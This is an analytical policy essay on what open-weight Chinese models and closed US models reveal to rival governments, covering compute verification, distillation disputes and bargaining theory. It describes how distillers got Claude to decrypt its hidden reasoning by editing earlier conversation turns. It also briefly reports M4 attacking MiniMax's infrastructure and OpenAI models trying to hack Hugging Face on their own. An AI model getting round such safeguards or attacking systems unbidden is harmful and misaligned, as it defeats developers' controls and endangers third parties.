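According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving hacking data out of the training text and practice tasks. Moonshot may therefore have no stronger version of K3.1 Pro on its servers. If so, the published weights accurately reflect the model Moonshot has, but understate the one it could build by putting the data back.

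Moonshot also said that it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's new policy likewise makes it harder to publish a model that matches or exceeds the best open one. Rules like these make published models less informative about internal ones as the companies improve. When a company's best model is well below the limit, the rule doesn't keep the company from publishing it. But if Moonshot publishes a model that is close to the frontier in hacking, its internal ability could be at that level or far beyond it.

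Outsiders know about the stronger M4 only because MiniMax announced it. If it had kept quiet, anyone testing the published weights would have found an ordinary model that was mediocre at some tasks. Other Chinese developers' silence is therefore weak evidence that they release everything they have.

### Changes in release policy

A developer can also stop publishing. Its last published model still shows the minimum its internal models can do, since the company doesn't lose abilities it has already shown, but that minimum becomes less useful over time. Based on the table above, six months without a new release could be enough for an internal model to succeed at most of the tasks that the published one completes only half the time.

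MiniMax has changed its practice more than once. It published the weights of M2 and M2.5 but at first offered M2.7 only as a hosted model, as CIW News' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* reported. It then promised M3's weights within ten days, and has now put off releasing M4's for several weeks. An analyst who expected M4's weights within ten days too would have been wrong. When M2.7 came out, a foreign government could at least query the hosted version, but with all the disadvantages of black-box access.

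A change could also affect every Chinese developer at once. Webster traces Xi's pairing of openness with control to a 2014 formula that calls development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. A government that insists on both can tighten the rules without reversing its position. ChinaTechNews reports that draft export controls from October would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that search for vulnerabilities. If Beijing adopts them, companies will have a legal reason to publish models weaker at hacking than the ones they keep.

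### What is known about unreleased models

The clearest American example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that the model, at its launch, could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company tested it on. In July 2026, the company's researchers reported using the model to find flaws in the mathematics of encryption as well as in its code. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affects systems in use today.

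A Chinese agency that could query only Anthropic's generally available models could not have measured any of this and would have had to rely on what Anthropic and the US government chose to publish. Selected outsiders could use Mythos Preview, and CAISI tested it, so it was not strictly an internal model. A foreign government has even less information about a model that has never been shared outside its developer.

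Evidence about Chinese internal models is thin, and most of it comes from MiniMax. On November 20, about two weeks before it launched M4, MiniMax published results from a research model called MiniMax's Internal Model, or MIM. The company tried MIM on CryptanalysisBench, a test that researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and elsewhere built from entries to the US standards agency's encryption competitions. The harder part of the test includes 135 schemes with no known practical attack, and MIM broke several of them. To attack one called LOCKER, it shrank a table of numbers from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the secret in two seconds. In the signature scheme DRS, it found that the official code had one "&" where it needed two, and used the mistake to forge signatures.

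MIM has no public weights and no API, though qualified researchers can ask for access by email, according to CoinLab. The attack code is public, so anyone can check that it recovers the secret without using the model. Published results can therefore establish a minimum level of capability for an internal model too. They don't show how much computing or human effort an attack took, and a company is unlikely to announce its most sensitive results.

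MIM may be an early or unrestricted form of M4, since MiniMax credits M4 with similar codebreaking feats. If so, the company had the model for at least two weeks before the launch. CoinLab treats them as separate models. If that is right, MiniMax is holding back both MIM and the full M4.

Developers can also use unreleased models in their own development work. According to Antipov, early versions of M4 helped prepare training data and tune the computing infrastructure for the final version. CIW News reports that MiniMax had earlier used versions of M2 to build an automated system for managing training data and evaluations. A head start of a few weeks may matter more than the table suggests, because the internal model speeds up work on its successor.

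All of this is MiniMax's own account, and the company has an interest in looking advanced. There is little comparable public evidence about unreleased models at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. If a Chinese company still publishes weights regularly, it is reasonable to assume for now that its internal models are one to three months ahead of its published ones in general ability. Because of the M4 case, no such estimate can safely be relied on for hacking ability.

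### How a foreign state could check

Governments could ask each other for proof instead of estimating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describe how this might work. A company can prove that it uses a particular model by submitting the model to a check. Proving that it has nothing better is much harder, because the company has to account for everything else its computers did.

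Secure hardware can establish which model a company is using. Some AI chips, including some of Nvidia's, can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner should not be able to inspect or alter. Scher and Thiergart suggest evaluating a model inside such an area, where only code that both governments have approved can run, and checking that its weights match those the company deploys. One way to check is to compare cryptographic fingerprints, which are short numbers calculated from each file. A file's fingerprint changes if any part of the file changes.

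Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of published weights, so a foreign inspector would know what to look for. If the weights behind the company's service have the same fingerprint, the service is running the published model. If they don't, the inspector learns only that the weights differ. A harmless 8-bit copy would have a different fingerprint from the 16-bit original, and so would a version with far greater hacking skill. Even a match wouldn't show whether the company has a stronger model on other machines.

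This method is not ready for use between rivals. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions soon but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still thought that governments could probably get round the protections, and listed untrusted suppliers among the main problems. M4 runs on chips from Huawei and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head. The US would hardly trust reports from those chips, and China has the same reason to doubt reports from Nvidia's.

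Published models could help develop the hardware. Much of the difficulty is in letting inspectors check a model without being able to steal it, and nobody needs to steal a published one. The two governments could run GLM-5.2 or Muse Spark Open in the sealed area, compare the results with those from their own copies, and invite experts to attack the set-up. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing, and published models would be a low-risk way to start both.

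**Accounting for computing use** is a way to look for models that a company has not declared. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors choose some entries, re-run part of the work on computers both sides trust, and check that the results match. They then subtract the confirmed work from the total the chips could have done. If too little is left to train a powerful model, the company can't have trained a secret one there.

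The 10,000 chips in the earlier example provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and the training run takes 6.25 million. If inspectors confirm 90% of the year's work, the remaining 8.76 million chip-hours are enough for a secret run of the same size, but if they confirm 95%, the remaining 4.38 million are too few. However, a company that already has a good model can train it further instead of starting again. According to Antipov, MiniMax used 20% as much compute for reinforcement learning on M4 as for its initial training, and plans to raise this to 50% in future versions. In the example, 20% of the training run is 1.25 million chip-hours, or about 1.4% of the year's total, so inspectors would have to confirm nearly 99% of the work to rule out a secret round of training on that scale.

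Inspectors can use a model's published weights to check its entry in the register. If they re-run the last recorded steps of its training, the result should closely match the published weights. If it doesn't, the register is wrong or the company altered the model before publishing it. Published weights don't help inspectors check the entries for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", but in November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and making suitable devices and detecting fake training records as unsolved problems, so full accounting is probably years away.

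**Inspections of data centres** could begin at once if the host government agreed. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Without this count, nobody could calculate how much computing was unaccounted for. But inspectors can't tell which model a rack of chips is running by looking at it. Published weights mainly provide a consistency check. If the declared chips could not have trained the published model in the time available, the developer must have used others.

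Inspectors also have to know where to go. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies are involved in making them. US export controls make this easier by concentrating advanced chips in fewer countries. They help less when a company like MiniMax can use chips from Chinese suppliers, because US export records don't cover sales between Chinese companies.

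**Interviews and whistleblowers** are the most direct way to find out what MiniMax removed from M4, since its engineers know. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, and think they could provide some assurance with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for a wide range of claims. But the engineers may be loyal to the company or the state, or afraid to talk. A model is also easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. A government that wanted to cheat could punish anyone who talked, so a whistleblower programme would need to protect its sources from their own state.

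Interviewers could use the weights to test some of what they hear. If an engineer said MiniMax had only trained the public M4 to refuse hacking requests, a tester could retrain it and see whether the hacking ability came back. But a tester could not use M4's weights to check an engineer's claim that the company has no other model.

Intelligence agencies can look for the same information. Baker and colleagues include them as a separate method because a state may be able to use them without any agreement. However, third parties find it harder to verify what an agency reports, and a government that confronted its rival with such a finding might have to reveal how it obtained the information.

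## What has the closed state already shown its rival?

Chinese companies have used closed American models on a large scale, even where the developers tried to keep them out. Chinese officials can also read what American companies and the US government publish about these models. So the United States has revealed something too, although much of what China has learned came from companies getting round American restrictions.

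### Hosted models through resellers

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how resellers get around this by opening many fraudulent accounts, spreading their customers' queries across them, and replacing each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed suspicious queries with ordinary ones to make them harder to spot.

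A Chinese testing agency could buy access in the same way and measure how well Claude does mathematics, science and everyday programming. But it could not be sure which model was answering, because a dishonest reseller can save money by substituting a cheaper one. Its questions would also pass through the reseller's and Anthropic's computers.

Filtering is the larger problem for assessing hacking skill. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their outer safeguards off, but the agency would be testing a filtered model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* concludes that the hacking abilities those tests revealed are nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces. If the agency ran the same tests through a reseller, it could easily mistake a blocked answer for a lack of skill.

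China could, however, read the published results. To show how far GLM-5.2 was behind American models, CAISI had to publish the American models' scores too, including those of Mythos Preview, which most paying customers could not use. The US government has therefore told China some things it couldn't learn through a reseller, though China has to take the scores on trust.

### Training on American answers

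Chinese developers have mostly wanted American models for distillation rather than testing. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model (the "teacher"), stores the answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to make similar answers more likely. The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's work. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

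In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much each company gained. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade answers, and even a grade of a few words can be useful to a developer. MiniMax was the quickest to adapt. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

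In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed a later, larger campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, with more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The campaign used almost 25,000 accounts, so each averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might need. To catch a campaign like this, a developer has to notice similar requests across thousands of accounts.

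Anthropic based its February accusations on network addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with these companies, and the post making the accusations defends export controls on chips. Other American developers have made similar complaints. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* describes an OpenAI memo that accuses DeepSeek. It also reports that Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models.

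Some of the more independent evidence comes from China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* draws on dozens of Chinese papers and finds that some models built partly in this way have military and policing uses. Together, these are strong evidence that distillation of American models is common in China, though they don't confirm Anthropic's figure for any one company.

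### The accusation against Moonshot

In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). It made a much more specific claim on July 22, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in a post that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

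Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, and Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before it published *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, did reply publicly. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, he pointed out that Fable came out on July 1 and Kimi K3 about two weeks later, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record.

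China's government first responded directly on July 27. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson also cites the short interval between American and Chinese releases, and says the accusations lack evidence or any legal basis. The spokesperson adds that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, but names none. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside China also pointed to the lack of evidence.

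The timing rules out Fable as the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because Moonshot could not have trained the model from scratch in two weeks. Fable could still have contributed, since a developer can add distilled answers in the last stages of training, and MiniMax's switch within a day suggests that a prepared company can start collecting them quickly. The timing also doesn't settle whether Moonshot used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

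The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's test results support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers should be good at most things and worse at hacking, as Kimi K3 was. This is weak evidence, because a developer that concentrated on ordinary programming could get the same pattern. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with a later claim in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Zhipu, another name for Z.ai, distilled the hacking abilities of leading US models. If Z.ai managed that, the filters were less effective than The Decoder's explanation requires. The public evidence does not settle whether Moonshot used Fable.

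The Chinese counter-accusation may well be true, but it describes a different situation. A US company that trains on a DeepSeek model published under the MIT licence has DeepSeek's permission, while Anthropic's terms forbid Chinese companies to do the same with Claude. Distillation is still not illegal, according to Reuters. CyberScoop reports that critics accuse American developers of building their own models on other people's work without consent or payment.

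### How companies can withdraw this access

A developer can train a student model to imitate a teacher's answers without learning how many parameters the teacher has or how its internal activity produces those answers. Distillers have come closest to looking inside by collecting the teacher's reasoning, which it writes out before its final answer. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, in Anthropic's own tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation considerably less effective, but the summaries are still useful to a distiller.

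Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before returning it to API users, who send it back with their next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Distillers got round the encryption by editing earlier parts of the conversation, which could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether the earlier conversation has changed. If it has, the user gets an error or has to continue without the old reasoning. Several models also now limit use of the reasoning to the account that produced it and any linked accounts, so a distiller whose account Anthropic has banned can't simply open a new one and reuse the old reasoning.

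Anthropic estimated in October that its new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If the same cut applied to the whole Alibaba campaign, collecting the same amount would take between 15 months and 12 years instead of six and a half weeks. These are upper estimates, since distillers can find new methods or move to a less protected American model. Distillers are also paying customers, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away.

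There are signs that the defences are working. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but has fallen behind schedule, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. If the source is right, the delay suggests that at least one leading Chinese company had come to rely on answers from American models and can't easily replace them. Kratsios had already argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios.

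So far, the developers have done much of the work of closing this channel. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government issued an order in June 2026 restricting foreign access to some models, but by October it had not used the Entity List, its trade blacklist, to punish any Chinese company for distillation.

### What developers publish about safety

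American companies disclose some information deliberately. The leading ones release new models with system cards, reports that describe how the company tested the model for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it added. Companies sometimes describe models that most people can't use, as Anthropic did when it published Mythos Preview's attacks on encryption schemes. A Chinese agency can learn from these documents that an ability exists before it can test it.

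Reports of misuse can be just as informative. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild and redeploy its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. A foreign intelligence service can learn from this what a skilled attacker can achieve with current AI, which is hard to tell from a benchmark score, and something about what Anthropic can detect. Incidents involving the models themselves also become public. The Decoder reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face on their own, and that Hugging Face had to work hard to stop them.

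Chinese developers have generally published less about safety. CAISI noted that for GLM-5.2, Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking ability, the security of agents or safeguards. This matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because outsiders can run the missing tests themselves, as CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute have done. If Anthropic left the same results out of a system card, a Chinese agency would have no good way to obtain them itself.

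Some Chinese companies became more forthcoming in late 2026. MiniMax disclosed that M4 had attacked the company's own infrastructure, which a developer would not do just to look responsible, and DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing weights. Concordia AI, an outside organization, ran a shutdown test on a DeepSeek model and got the sort of result that American companies put in system cards. These separate disclosures don't yet amount to a regular practice of reporting the same tests for every major model.

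The Chinese government sees much more. Any company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must register it and submit a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages (Sun, 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*). The assessment covers 31 kinds of content risk, emergency plans and the origin of the training data, which a US agency can't recover from the weights. China's internet regulator had registered 748 services by the end of 2025. The assessments are probably less useful on hacking, since they concentrate on what content a service may show the public. They also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

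### What each side can see

| | What China can see of closed US models | What the US can see of published Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Filtered answers through resellers, and published scores | Results of its own tests on the weights |
| Internal workings | Very little, apart from some extracted reasoning | The weights and design, but not the training data |
| Safety testing | System cards and reports of misuse and incidents | Few results from developers, but it can run its own tests |
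| Internal models | Selected results that companies choose to publish | Selected results, mostly from MiniMax |

In the first two rows, the US can see much more of its rival's models than China can. China has the advantage only in the safety results that developers report themselves, and the US can make up much of that difference by running its own tests. Neither government can see much of the other's internal models.

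Chinese companies shared their model weights willingly, as American companies and agencies did their safety documents and test scores. But Chinese companies took the resold access and the distilled answers against the developers' wishes, which makes it awkward for either government to count those two in a negotiation. Washington can hardly present something it calls theft as a gift, and Beijing can't acknowledge receiving it while its Commerce Ministry denies that the distillation happened.

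American companies can cut off resold access to their models, though doing so has drawbacks, while Chinese companies can't recall weights that others have downloaded. But American companies can't take everything back either, because Chinese developers still have the answers they collected, and a model trained on those answers keeps its abilities after Anthropic closes the accounts. Published documents also stay public once people have copies. Either side can still decide to reveal less about its next model.

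## Does access given to everyone count as a concession?

If the US and Chinese governments negotiate over internal models, China may want the weights that Chinese companies have already published to count as a concession. The US can reply that the companies published them for their own reasons and that it owes nothing in return.

### What makes an act a concession

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. In his account, two parties reach a bargain when one makes a final, sufficient concession because it thinks the other won't. A concession is therefore a response to someone who is holding out.

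An act counts as a concession only if the giver loses something by it, could have withheld it, and offers it in return for something. Suppose a company raises wages in January because it can't find enough staff, then in March asks the union to accept longer shifts in exchange for that rise. The rise cost the company money, and the company could have refused it. But the union already has the rise and knows the company gave it because it needed staff, so the union has no reason to give anything up in return.

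Access given to everyone can still count as a concession. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in world trade, a country that agrees to cut a tariff for one trading partner normally has to cut it for all of them. Negotiators still treat the cut as a concession, because the country held it back until somebody offered something in return. Beijing could likewise have told Washington that it would let Moonshot publish Kimi K3's weights for the whole world once the US relaxed a particular export control. There is no public sign that it made such an offer.

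### What publishing costs

Most of the evidence on why Chinese companies publish their models concerns what the companies gain. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product and strategy director at Z.ai, which kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li said that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous for publishing a model and still earn money from its API. He added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

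If Li is right, Z.ai gave up few American sales by publishing, because it would have made few anyway. His remark is second-hand and covers one company. But companies usually prefer to look generous, so an admission that it had little choice is fairly credible.

A shortage of computing power is another motive for publishing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% as much computing power as the US. A company short of chips can't serve the world from its own data centres, but if it publishes the weights, other people will run the model on their hardware and improve it at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, since they can tune their products to a model whose weights they have. They need the help, because Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

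The Chinese state also has reasons to favor open weights. Cheung and Wang point out that government, financial and military users with the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no provider can cut them off. But the state could get this benefit without worldwide publication, because a company can supply the weights to domestic users alone, as MiniMax plans to do with M4's restricted capabilities. Influence abroad better explains worldwide publication. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

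This is common among companies that give technology away. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, lists recruitment, prestige and a way to compare in-house work with outside standards among the private benefits of openness. He also describes how inventors can profit from an idea they give away if they own something it makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that publishes a new extraction technique still gains if it owns ore that nobody could reach before. For Chinese technology companies, the assets that gain value are chips and cloud services.

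Publishing weights can reduce a company's revenue, though. Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue, according to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite. Publishing may also weaken China's strategic position. Bostrom reasons that when everyone has the same algorithms, computing power and data account for most of the remaining differences between developers. He was writing about code and research, not weights, but a download includes the model's design. If American companies can copy a good Chinese design and run it on many times as many chips, China has helped the side with more hardware.

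A senior engineer at Z.ai, by contrast, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the models changes little for China's security, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with them, and the US, which does, already has stronger ones. If the engineer is right, the releases give a Chinese negotiator a poor basis for demanding a large return.

Some writers go further and deny that openness puts a state at a disadvantage. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* explains Arthur Kantrowitz's 1989 argument that secrecy harms a state in the long run and that openness leads to better technology than its adversaries have. But Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. A Chinese citizen learns little about government policy from a model's weights, so Kantrowitz's argument applies more to open societies than to open models.

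A benefit to the giver does not rule out a concession either. Economists generally think that a country gains from cutting its own tariffs, yet trade negotiators exchange such cuts as concessions because each side believes the other might not make them otherwise. Washington has little reason to believe that Chinese companies might otherwise have withheld their weights, since they had many other reasons to publish them. Publishing the weights meets the cost condition only weakly.

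### Who could have withheld the weights

The companies could have kept their models closed, as ByteDance has done with Doubao and Alibaba with Qwen4-Max. Z.ai would have found this unattractive if it meant losing American users.

Beijing could probably have stopped these releases too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to publish a model as capable as Kimi K3. By then, according to Cheung and Wang, the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. From that point, Beijing's inaction looks more like a choice. Releases from 2023 or 2024 are harder to credit to the state, because there is less evidence that senior officials were considering limits then.

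Beijing also has a reason not to claim too much control. If it says it could have stopped every release, other governments can hold it responsible when criminals misuse a Chinese model. Schelling observed that weakness is often an advantage in bargaining, because a government that can't control something can't concede it. But a government that responds to complaints about a release by saying it had no control will struggle to take credit for that release later.

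### What return the publisher asked for

Robert Keohane's article on reciprocity, in International Organization (1986), distinguishes two kinds of exchange. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange items of equal value, as in a treaty under which each side scraps 100 missiles. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners may be a group, nobody measures the values exactly, and norms of obligation matter more. Neighbours who lend each other tools, for example, don't keep accounts, but they eventually become less helpful to one who only borrows.

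Publishing weights doesn't fit specific reciprocity, because the companies didn't name a partner or say what they wanted in return. It could still be part of an unspoken bargain. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* defines tacit bargaining as an attempt to manipulate another state's policy choices through behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges. But the known motives for publishing concern customers, chips and influence in developing countries, and none depends on a change in US policy.

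Another test is whether the access depends on what the other side does. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) describes arms control by unilateral action that continues only as long as the other side matches it. Its example is the pause in nuclear testing at the time, when the US and the Soviet Union had both stopped without a signed agreement and each would probably have resumed if the other had. Most of the leading Chinese companies, by contrast, have kept publishing model weights although their main American rivals have not, and they have not linked their new delays and conditions to American openness.

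Schelling adds that the other side must be able to infer from the action what is being proposed and what would count as a return. The psychologist Charles Osgood similarly suggested, in a talk covered by *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), that a unilateral initiative should be peaceful in itself and offer "a template for equivalent activities on the other side". If one side publishes weights, the obvious equivalent is for the other to publish weights too. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published some, so Washington could say that American companies have already responded in kind, though not with their best models. Nobody could infer from a Chinese release of weights that the expected return was a look at Anthropic's unreleased models.

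Beijing has a better argument under diffuse reciprocity. China has presented its models as a benefit to the world, especially to developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises to help such countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that Beijing launched a decade earlier, except that this time China has already handed over the main benefit. If the members adopt Chinese standards or support China in international bodies, China will have received a return from the group.

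But the US isn't a member of this group in practice, and it hasn't accepted an obligation to give something in return for published weights. It could also point to its own earlier contribution, since many Chinese labs built their first language models on Meta's Llama. Diffuse reciprocity has no agreed way to decide which side owes the other.

Leaving the obligation vague is risky for whoever gives first. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that in a sequential exchange, the party that moves first has to trust the other and may be exploited. A state can reduce that risk by stating what it expects before it gives. China's developers gave first, and as far as the public record shows, neither they nor Beijing asked for anything specific in return.

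### Whether an unrequested act can show good faith

An act that fails as a concession can still be useful as evidence of a state's intentions. If a state makes a sacrifice that nobody demanded, its rival may conclude that the state is serious about cooperating and become more willing to negotiate.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make such a signal believable. They can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that they would be punished at home for breaking. Both work because a leader who didn't mean the signal would be unwilling to take on the expense or the risk of punishment. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

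Publishing weights is closer to sinking costs, since no one can recover the weights afterwards. Only the extra cost of publishing the model can serve as a signal, not the cost of training it, because the company would have trained it anyway. The US learns little from even that extra cost if a state with no interest in cooperation would also have allowed the release.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing sincerely wants to cooperate on AI safety. A sincere government would allow publication with a probability of 90%, and an insincere one with a probability of 80%, because publishing is good for business either way. After seeing a release, Washington should raise its estimate to

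0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%

The release barely changes the estimate. If publishing meant giving up so much that an insincere government would allow it only 20% of the time, the same formula would give 82%. Given the motives Li and others describe, Chinese releases are much closer to the first case.

Osgood's theory is the best-known argument for going first. His 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* proposed a strategy called GRIT, in which one side takes small conciliatory steps and invites the other to follow. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces his six rules. The table compares them with the Chinese releases.

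| Osgood's rule | Chinese releases of weights |
|---|---|
| Take more risk only as the other side reciprocates | Companies have published stronger models while the leading US ones stayed closed |
| Vary the type and place of the steps | All the steps are of one type |
| Keep the opponent from predicting each step | Companies often announce the date in advance |
| Sincerely intend to reduce tension | The stated motives are mostly commercial |
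| Announce each step as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite a return | Companies announce the releases but ask the US for nothing |
| Continue for a considerable time, whatever the other side does | Companies have done this since at least January 2025 |

Only the last rule clearly fits. Publishing weights is also irreversible, a difference from Osgood's steps that the rules don't show. Matthew Bunn's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) explains that each step was supposed to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state that took it, but large enough to convince the adversary of a real change.

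President Kennedy's decision in June 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere was much closer to what Osgood had in mind. Kennedy promised that the US would not resume as long as other states also refrained, so Moscow knew how to respond. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments soon agreed on a hotline and then on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

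Kennedy may not have been following a plan. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. If Bundy was right, a state can benefit from a good first step without a complete strategy. That helps the case for counting Chinese releases as good faith, though Kennedy at least made his condition clear.

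The exchange lost momentum by the autumn. West Germany objected, an election was approaching, and the Soviet Union began offering initiatives of its own that Washington would have had to match. Early success may also be a poor guide to what happens later. Bidgood, who argued in 2020 for reviving GRIT between the US and Russia, acknowledges the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's criticism that nothing in the method ensures a partner will stay trustworthy as the stakes rise. Exchanging access to internal models would carry much higher stakes than exchanging access to published ones.

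Reciprocal steps without a treaty have also worked when the stakes were higher. A report by the Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) examined their use after the Cold War, when both sides could cut weapons faster than diplomats could write treaties. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Like Kennedy, he told the other side what he wanted, calling on the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

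People who favour unilateral steps disagree about whether to ask for anything in return. Osgood wanted an explicit invitation to reciprocate, whereas *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 essay, holds that a step is a genuine unilateral initiative only if it comes with no demand for reciprocation. By that stricter standard, Beijing would weaken its claim to good faith as soon as it demanded something from Washington in return for the releases.

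Bostrom suggests that developers could create goodwill by committing to openness in a way they can't easily abandon, because rivals would then expect to share the benefits even if they lost the race. He warns that a policy of openness isn't a credible commitment to share if it can be reversed. A binding promise from China to keep publishing would therefore be a stronger sign of good faith than its releases so far. But China could then no longer threaten to stop, and that threat may be the most useful bargaining tool it has left.

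The releases may still deserve some goodwill. They let CAISI examine Chinese models for dangerous abilities without relying on anyone's claims about them, and a government determined to conceal its companies' progress would not have allowed them. This gives Washington a reason to take a Chinese proposal seriously, but not to make concessions in return.

### A worked bargain

Publication can change what a state must offer to reach an agreement. Suppose, for example, that a closed state and a publishing state are considering a full exchange, in which each lets the other examine both its best released model and its best internal one. The publishing state's developers have released a model as a hosted service but have not yet published its weights. The numbers below are illustrative and use arbitrary units.

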